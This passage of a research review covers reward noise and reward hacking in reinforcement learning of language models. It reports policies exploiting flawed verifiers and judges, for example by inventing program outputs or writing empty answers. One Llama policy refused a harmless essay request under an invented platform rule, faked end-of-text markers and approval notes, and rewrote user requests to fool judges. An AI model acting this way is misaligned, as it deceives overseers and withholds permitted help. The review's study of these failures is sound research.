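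With a fixed amount of training, though, slower learning produces a worse model. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The theory also predicts that false positives would hurt more here, because they do more harm while good answers are rare, and even the model trained with clean rewards failed about four problems in five.

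Other policies have learned despite far more noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. On a randomly chosen share of questions, they flipped the reward of every answer, so that wrong answers received 1 and right answers 0. With no flips, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With flips on 40% of questions, it still peaked at 72.0%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

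Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together because they expected flips on single answers to do little more than slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found the opposite. They trained on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests that an answer passed. Errors affected all the answers in a group together in some runs and each answer independently in others. The table shows the best score each policy reached on 90 held-out problems.

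| Errors, at a 10% rate | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole group, all three tests flipped | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Whole group, each test flipped separately | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Single answers, all three tests flipped | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single answers, each test flipped separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors on single answers lower the score by 3 to 5 points, compared with at most 1.4 points for errors shared by the group. Most rows are based on only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same in both models.

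The false positive and false negative rates are 10% in every noisy row, so error rates cannot explain the gap. The gap probably arises because GRPO compares answers within a group. Flipping all the rewards in a group exactly reverses its advantages. At a 10% rate, nine groups in ten update the policy in the right direction and one updates it equally strongly in the wrong direction, so the average update is 80% of the clean one.

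If all eight answers in a group are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects all of them, their scores are still equal and the policy does not change. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, and the update is pure noise. With independent errors at a 10% rate, 57% of all-correct groups would contain at least one wrongly rejected answer. All-correct groups become common late in training, when the policy gets most problems right.

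Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group errors for Qwen3 8B. At rates up to 20%, the model's average late in training stayed within 1 point of the control's 0.890. It was 2 points below the control at 30% and dropped much further from 40% onwards. These figures are rough because there were so few problems and runs, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The set-up also limited the harm from errors in two ways. The experimenters redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so no problem was persistently misjudged. They also left intact a penalty for answers that lacked a code block, so the policy received some reliable feedback even at a 50% error rate.

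Llama-3.1-8B is the main exception to this tolerance. Lv and colleagues found that it learned less than Qwen even from clean rewards and learned poorly from noisy ones, which they attributed to weaker reasoning ability. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. That error rate gives J = 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. The model may be fragile in this kind of training. When Plesner and colleagues trained it on error-free unit tests, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

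Training settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping (a limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability). Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. The KL penalty could explain some of the remaining loss, since it makes the final accuracy depend on J no matter how long training lasts.

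### Learning without correct rewards

Qwen's result with 40% flips looks less impressive beside another run in which Lv and colleagues did not check answers. They rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, and penalised repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2% but later fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for a final answer.

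So a reward that ignored whether the answer was right produced, at least briefly, about 65 of the 71 points gained with accurate rewards. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning habits the model acquired in pretraining, and that a wrong answer can still contain reasoning worth reinforcing. A policy may therefore score well after noisy training because it needed to learn little from the rewards, and not only because it averaged out the errors.

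Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, another open model, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may amplify a style of reasoning the model already favoured, or the model may have seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

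Claims of robustness have also been based on faulty data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers in a training set that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong. After rechecking the set, they trained a model on reference answers that were actually wrong, and it did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on correct answers. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise did no better than basic GRPO.

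The wrong references were mistakes the model had made, so each one rewarded a particular wrong answer that the model was already inclined to give. A random flip instead rewards every wrong answer to a question. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

Even 9.8 points is surprisingly little, because the theory predicts no improvement when every reference is wrong. No right answer can then pass, so J cannot be above zero. The policy probably still benefited from habits that do not depend on correctness, as in the experiment that rewarded phrases. The damage was more visible when the policy had several attempts at each problem, because it then did worse than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang also found that real annotation mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12% in a task that turns questions into database queries.

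### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the question or answer. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, so the error rate can change during training.

The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers in expressions such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Egashira and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four answers per question. They could generate unlimited new questions, so the policy never saw the same one twice. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 test questions, with one attempt per question. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training.

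| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with a harmless keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with a harmful keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

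Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, although marking right answers wrong lowered OLMo's by 13.5. The verifier that accepted near misses did more damage because the policy quickly learned to produce them. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

With the harmless keyword, the policy added the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly. The harmful keyword was associated with a bad way of solving the problem, and the policy also learned to imitate running a program and then state an invented output. Its performance ended far below where it started.

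J does not predict this collapse. The keyword rule passes extra wrong answers but never fails a right one, so J cannot drop below zero. The theory behind J assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Here a wrong answer passes exactly when it contains the keyword, so the policy can learn to earn reward by including it. The keyword is probably easier to reinforce than correct arithmetic, because it works on every question while the arithmetic differs each time. Once almost every answer contains the keyword, the scores within each group are equal and training no longer corrects the policy.

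To predict which triggers would do harm, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

S_t is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each answer would get from an error-free verifier. The conditional advantage C(t) is the average of A* over S_t. In a group of four answers with one right, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase found in two of the wrong answers therefore has a conditional advantage of −0.58, and a phrase found in the right answer and one wrong answer has +0.58. Because advantages average zero within a group, multiplying C(t) by the trigger's frequency gives the covariance between containing the trigger and the true advantage. This is close to the covariance between score and true value that determines whether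 KL-penalised training helps.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Their four worked examples show how frequency and conditional advantage combine:

| Share of answers with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

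The phrases in the first two rows were about equally strong signs of a wrong answer, but only the more frequent one came to dominate the policy's responses. The rarer one died out as the policy learned to answer correctly, and the result was close to that of clean training. The phrases associated with right answers spread even when they were rare, and accuracy then stalled.

The error rate at the start of training did little to predict the harm that followed. In the first row, at most about 16% of wrong answers can have contained the phrase, so J began at roughly 0.84 or higher. Random errors at that rate would only slow training slightly. In another comparison, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models did worse, probably because the errors now consistently pushed the policy's answers in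 one direction.

An unreliable trigger is much less dangerous. When the harmful keyword worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but C(t) is computed with the error-free verifier, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is the difference in expected reward. If the trigger always works, a wrong answer containing it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. If it works half the time, the wrong answer gets 0.5 on average, so a right answer still gets more.

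Occasional checks by an accurate verifier have a similar effect. Egashira and colleagues used the true verifier on every second step, so the harmful keyword earned a reward on only half of the steps, and the collapse did not occur. Using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, but it repaired most of the damage from the milder errors. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then passed everything, so nearly all the learning came from the steps with the true verifier.

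Systematic false negatives did little harm to accuracy, but they changed how the policy answered. In the extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the program identifying the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a delay in improvement but miss the change in behaviour.

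The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but not for every starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the harmful keyword during training, so that error had no effect on it. But rewarding near misses, which had only stalled the other models, made this one collapse in most settings. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to push it toward fully correct ones. Developers therefore need to know what the policy tends to write before they can assess a verifier's errors.

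### Why the same error rate can be harmless or ruinous

Gupta and Joshi explain most of the conflicting results by the kind of error involved. Random errors mainly slow learning. Systematic errors gradually lower accuracy or have a bounded effect if the policy cannot trigger them, but they may stall or ruin training if it can. Within each kind, a higher error rate does more harm. Lv and colleagues' mild losses are compatible with Zhu and Kang's larger ones because the first experiment used random flips and the second used the model's own mistakes.

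Errors that were not injected also fit this account. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests passed some wrong programs. Training reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, but held-out accuracy hardly changed, and the wrongly passed programs did not become more common over 800 steps. In another study, a language model judge could be led to pass empty answers. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into writing nothing, and the policy settled into this behavior within about 170 steps.

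Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version when they replaced unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from that judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct answers they saw, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues did one run per judge and do not claim to know whether the policy had found a specific weakness.

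It is less clear which error rate developers should reduce first. Plesner and colleagues do not generally recommend prioritising precision (making sure that answers which pass are right), although Gupta and Joshi cite them as doing so. Their experiment could not support that advice, because its unequal errors affected whole groups, and swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged for most groups. Rad and colleagues' scores at J = 0.3 are better evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives, at least on problems that the policy usually fails.

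The survey's explanation is also based on a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards, so the safe level of noise could be lower for other models and tasks.

### Flipped preference labels

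The usual way to inject noise into preference data is to swap the better and worse answers in a fixed, randomly chosen share of pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does this to imitate annotators who are careless or disagree. These errors affect the policy only through a reward model, whose training combines thousands of labels, whereas the flips in the mathematics experiments reach the policy directly.

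In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), the accuracy of reward models barely changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, but their predicted probability that the better answer wins moved towards 0.5. This is because flipping labels brings the preference rate in the data closer to 50%. If people prefer one answer 90% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, that answer wins in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it still gets the higher reward, but the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66.

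Random label errors can thus produce a reward model that ranks answers well but scores them closer together, which an accuracy test would not detect. With limited data, the reward model may also fit some of the wrong labels. It then repeats those mistakes whenever the policy produces a similar answer, so errors that were random in the labels become systematic in training.

Lv and colleagues came closest to following such effects through to an online policy. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions using reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, rather than flipping labels. GPT-4o compared the trained policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% reward model beat the 75% policy by a net 4% of comparisons and the 65% policy by about 25%. The variance of the scores fell along with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 to 0.067, so the experiment doesn't show which of the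 two caused the decline.

Policies trained offline may be more sensitive to flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that flipping 10% more labels can reduce the win rate by 30%. This finding is hard to compare directly with results on reward model accuracy, because it concerns methods such as DPO and because a win rate can fall when a reward model's accuracy would not.

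The supposedly clean labels in these experiments contain errors too. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flipped the human labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of one public dataset and 20% of another. DPO gave better results with the flipped labels than with the originals. At least some of the human labels were therefore probably wrong, so experiments that add flips to such data measure the harm from errors beyond those already there.

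Correcting labels can also help online training. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), PPO was more stable when the reward model was trained with less weight on preferences that looked incorrect or ambiguous. Those runs had no KL penalty to stabilize training. Flipping suspect labels also improved results if the researchers could accurately identify the wrong ones.

The distinction between random and exploitable errors probably also applies to open-ended answers, but training on such answers may be less tolerant of reward errors than training on mathematics. Mistakenly rewarding a wrong solution may still help the policy, because the solution can contain useful reasoning, whereas mistakenly rewarding flattery teaches the policy to flatter.

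Gupta and Joshi describe two such experiments with judges that score answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. In one, reversing the meaning of the criteria lowered the trained policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving criteria out lowered scores only gradually. In the other, researchers gave judges eight different biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task.

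## Experiments that vary the judge and keep a stronger one as the measure

No program can find the mistakes a reward model or LLM judge makes on open-ended requests, so researchers train the policy on one judge's scores and measure the result with a stronger "gold" judge. They can then replace the training judge with a larger or slower one and see whether the gold score changes.

In the first such experiments, from 2022, larger reward models trained on more labels let the policy improve for longer before it got worse. In 2026, the same design produced policies that got very high scores from the stronger "gold" judge, but they refused harmless requests and padded their answers with text praising the refusal.

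### The original design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then used PPO to train a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters on each smaller model's scores, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

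The training reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Setting the slope of the second curve to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

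For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell smoothly as reward model size increased. In these fits, a larger reward model mainly lets the policy train on it for longer before the gold score drops.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many labels raised it substantially. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same loss on held-out labels are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. If this holds, developers could increase either model size or the number of labels, whichever is cheaper.

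A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the training reward at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also used the fitted curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If a developer splits a run into k equal stretches and retrains the reward model before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β and that the distances are additive.

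These measurements are now history, since they come from GPT-3 models and a single gold model. They also left open how the gold score depends on the number of labels, because α and β did not change with data as regularly as they did with size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a formula for this. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

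$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

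To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000, and an equal further gain would take about 15 million. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so an online run might not follow the same curve.

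### Two studies in which better reward models stopped helping

Two studies from 2024 questioned whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 language models with fewer than a billion parameters to write long answers to factual questions. They used PPO with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved each reward model at many stages of its training. The saved versions ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on a highly accurate reward model leads to overfitting.

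In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that better reward models produced better policies up to a point, after which further improvement made no difference. They made ten starting policies and ten reward models from LLaMA2-7B by varying the amount of training data, and ran PPO on every combination, using questions from Stack Exchange. GPT-4 graded the trained policies' answers from 1 to 10.

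Neither result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models with more parameters or more data led to higher gold scores. Both are also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Lv and colleagues, in which more accurate reward models produced better policies. Short training runs, small models or differences in the spread of the scores might explain the conflict.

Short training is a plausible explanation for the plateau. Each PPO run in *It Takes Two* lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 32, or about 6,400 answers, and updated only a small set of added weights. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy matters more as training goes on, so these runs may have ended before the advantage of the best reward models appeared.

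Harder training is a weaker explanation for the accuracy paradox, because it should have moved the best policies further from their starting models on every task. For the smallest T5 model, the KL divergence was higher with the best-performing reward model than with the most accurate one for factuality and completeness, but lower for relevance.

Model size does not explain much either. The paradox appeared in all three sizes of T5, though none was large. Lu and colleagues worked with a 7-billion-parameter model. They also checked reward models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones judged the policies' answers no better.

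A reward model that gives similar scores to different answers to a prompt can be accurate and still train a model slowly, so score spread might explain why the most accurate reward model was not the best-performing one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that the best-performing reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Score spread could therefore explain the results on two of the three tasks, but only loosely. They measured how rewards varied over a training run, whereas the theory concerns the spread among answers to one prompt.

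A simpler explanation for the paradox is chance combined with a weak measure. The settings list a single random seed, and the comparison picks the best policy from many reward models and stages of training. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. The models that graded the policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, less than one percentage point above the best training reward models. Such graders can't reliably identify the better of two similar policies, though they would not necessarily favour middling reward models. The study is therefore weak evidence that a more accurate reward model harms the policy.

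Lu and colleagues have better evidence for what caused their plateau. They asked people with computer science expertise to compare two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts. Their best reward model disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. It did well on ready-made pairs from the same source, so the problem was specific to the answers the policies wrote. Agreement with people stayed between 60.4% and 60.7% as the underlying model grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, even though the policies and reward models improved slightly on their own tests. Extra benchmark accuracy may therefore have made no difference because it didn't improve judgments of the policy's answers.

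They then removed the prompts on which the reward model disagreed with people, and the trained policy improved. An automatic version of this filter needs no human labels. GPT-4 writes 30 bad answers to each prompt, and a formula scores the prompt by combining how much the reward model overrates each answer with how likely the policy is to produce it. Dropping the 20% of prompts with the worst scores also improved the policy, while dropping a random 20% did not. This fits the theory that overrated answers do harm mainly when the policy is likely to write them.

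### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the gold-judge design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to test whether an LLM judge trains a better policy if it reasons before scoring. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning. It scored answers from 0 to 9 for how well they carried out the user's request. The researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of these judgments.

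The *non-reasoning judges*, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The *reasoning judges*, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, but its main effect was to reduce malformed outputs from 5–10% of verdicts to under 1%.

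Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the judges agreed with the gold judge. Alpha is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For numerical scores, it compares the average squared difference between two judges with the difference expected by chance. An alpha of 87.8 means that the average squared difference is 12.2% of the chance level, not that 87.8% of verdicts were correct.

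The judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on open-ended requests using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Each reward was the average of all ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, rather than the single most likely score. Two answers whose most likely score is 7 can therefore receive different rewards.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking the reward. The training reward climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, much as larger reward models had in 2022, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent reward hacking. Adding a KL penalty, tested at four strengths on Llama with that judge, did not prevent it either.

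With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then sharply. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the gold judge and by how the gold score changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking, as above |
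| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Keeps rising, to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Keeps rising, to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Reward hacking, as above |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as above |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict how well its policies scored. The distilled 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, yet its policies got far higher gold scores. The 8B judge without distillation had almost exactly the same agreement as the distilled 4B judge, but its policies did not get high gold scores. Giving the 14B judge a rubric written by the gold judge for each request raised its agreement above every other judge's in the table, and its policies still did not get high gold scores. Reasoning wasn't enough either, since only the distilled reasoning judges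 produced high gold scores. The smallest distilled judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, delayed the fall in gold score but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies trained with distilled reasoning judges had learned to mislead the gold judge too. The policies' high gold scores therefore don't show that these judges solve reward hacking.

In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change to succeed. The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge refused, claiming that the platform's rules did not allow it to write text. It then printed a line that made the answer appear to have ended and a note, seemingly from someone else, approving the refusal. Finally, it invented a rule that banned exactly this kind of essay and repeated several times that the user had broken it. The gold judge accepted the invented rule as real,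 judged the refusal correct, and gave the answer a 9. All 100 of the policy's answers that Liu and colleagues checked used the same strategy.

Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in early experiments, so they had already instructed the judges to treat text designed to win a high score as very poor quality. Adding rules aimed at this particular pattern did not help the gold judge detect it.

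The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The same Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, above Gemini 2.5 and close to the 92.4% of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. It scored 39.1% on the harder technical questions. Policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well, so how well the trick carries over to another judge seems to depend on the starting policy.

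Gao and colleagues did not account for this kind of failure in their curves because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a judge. They warned that the curves might break down once models could. The Llama policy did not have to be stronger than the judges it misled. It has 8 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion for the gold judge, but reinforcement learning gave it many chances to come across an answer that worked, and then reinforced that answer.

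Training length also matters because the jump in gold score came late. A run that stopped at step 600 would have shown a modest, steady improvement, and a developer might have concluded that the judge was safe. The essay example comes from step 1,100, so it is unclear how much of the slower early rise was a real improvement.

### What the extra accuracy costs

To see how much reasoning a judge needs, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge, each on gold-judge reasoning of a different length. The last column of the table shows an estimate of the reasoning needed to score eight answers to each of their 117,000 training prompts once, which takes 936,000 verdicts.

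| Reasoning effort | Agreement | Tokens of reasoning per verdict | Tokens for one pass over the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.9 | 43 | 40 million |
| Medium | 86.0 | 200 | 190 million |
| High | 89.3 | 982 | 920 million |

Each step up in reasoning effort, from low to medium and from medium to high, takes nearly five times as many tokens, but the first adds 6.1 points of agreement and the second only 3.3. Agreement alone gives little reason to use high effort, especially as the 14B judge reached 87.8 without any reasoning. In policy training, however, low effort led to the worst reward hacking of the three, and medium effort led to lower gold scores on average than high effort. The policies with the highest gold scores got them by deceiving the gold judge, so these results don't show whether the longer reasoning justified the extra tokens.

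The judge also needs its own hardware. Liu and colleagues trained each policy on 32 A100 GPUs and used another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, or roughly 3,800 GPU-hours each for the policy and the judge. Based on the times they report, training a reasoning judge takes very roughly another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, not counting the compute for the gold judge's labels. A developer can reuse a trained judge for later policies, but every run still needs compute for the judge's verdicts.

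Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute, because eight answers form 28 pairs. On the same hardware, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored answers one at a time. Liu and colleagues therefore tried only 8B pairwise judges, with Llama as the policy.

After training, the non-reasoning pairwise judge picked the same answer as the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge did so on 94.8%. The non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge nearly matched o3 on both parts of Arena-Hard-V2, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions.

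This policy had also learned to manipulate the judge. It added false end-of-text messages, praised its own answers, and rewrote the user's request to include extra requirements that its answer met and the competitor's did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked the competitor down. The pairwise judge cost more and agreed with the gold judge on nearly 95% of comparisons, but the policy trained with it was better at deceiving judges on difficult questions than the one trained on single scores.

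### What a gold score can establish

A gold judge gives better evidence of failure than of success. If the training reward rises while the gold score falls, the policy has probably learned to produce something that the training judge overrates. The gold judge could be wrong about the new answers, but checking a few samples would settle that. Liu and colleagues' results with non-reasoning judges are therefore fairly strong evidence of reward hacking, especially since all three policies showed it.

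If scores from both the training judge and the gold judge rise, the answers may be better, or the two judges may share a weakness. Distillation makes a shared weakness more likely because the training judge learns to reason like the gold judge, including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. In their experiment, that access was necessary for high gold scores, but the same results would appear if distillation mainly passed on the gold judge's weaknesses.

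A small calculation shows how a gold judge can rank two training judges in the wrong order. Suppose that the true value of an answer has variance 1 across answers, and that the gold judge's score is the true value plus an error that also has variance 1. Judge A's score is the gold judge's score plus a further error with variance 0.25. Judge B's score is the true value plus an error of its own with variance 1. The true value and the three errors are independent and normally distributed, and the policy trains on each judge until its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.5.

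| | Judge A, copies the gold judge | Judge B, makes its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the gold judge | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Rise in the gold score | 1.33 | 0.71 |
| Rise in true value | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Judge A agrees with the gold judge far more than judge B does, and training on it raises the gold score almost twice as much, but judge B produces a slightly better policy. The gold score measures judge B's true gain correctly on average, because judge B's errors are unrelated to the gold judge's, but half of judge A's measured gain comes from errors it shares with the gold judge. The true value still rises when the errors are normally distributed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, however, the policy could exploit the shared error and ended up refusing requests it should have answered.

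A gold judge is therefore most informative when its errors differ from those of the training judge. Using a different model family helps, but may not be enough. Liu and colleagues chose a gold judge from outside the Qwen family to avoid bias, yet both that judge and GPT-4.1, which came from outside their experiment, gave high scores to fake refusals. Gao and colleagues had also suggested that reward models may be too similar to one another for results from synthetic experiments to carry over to real ones.

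Even a gold judge with independent errors measures only how well training satisfied that judge's preferences. Human labelers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and an experiment that replaces them with a model leaves out this source of error. Curves such as Gao and colleagues' therefore show how well a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not whether users are better off.

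Some checks don't depend on another judge's overall score. Either counting refusals of harmless requests or comparing the length of answers with the length each user asked for would have exposed the failure of Liu and colleagues' Llama policy. Such checks only catch failures that someone has thought of. Reading a sample of answers can reveal unexpected ones, although trained models can mislead human readers too. Here, reading 100 answers overturned the conclusion from a run that used more than 7,000 processor-hours.

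## Do benchmark scores and judging formats predict the trained model?

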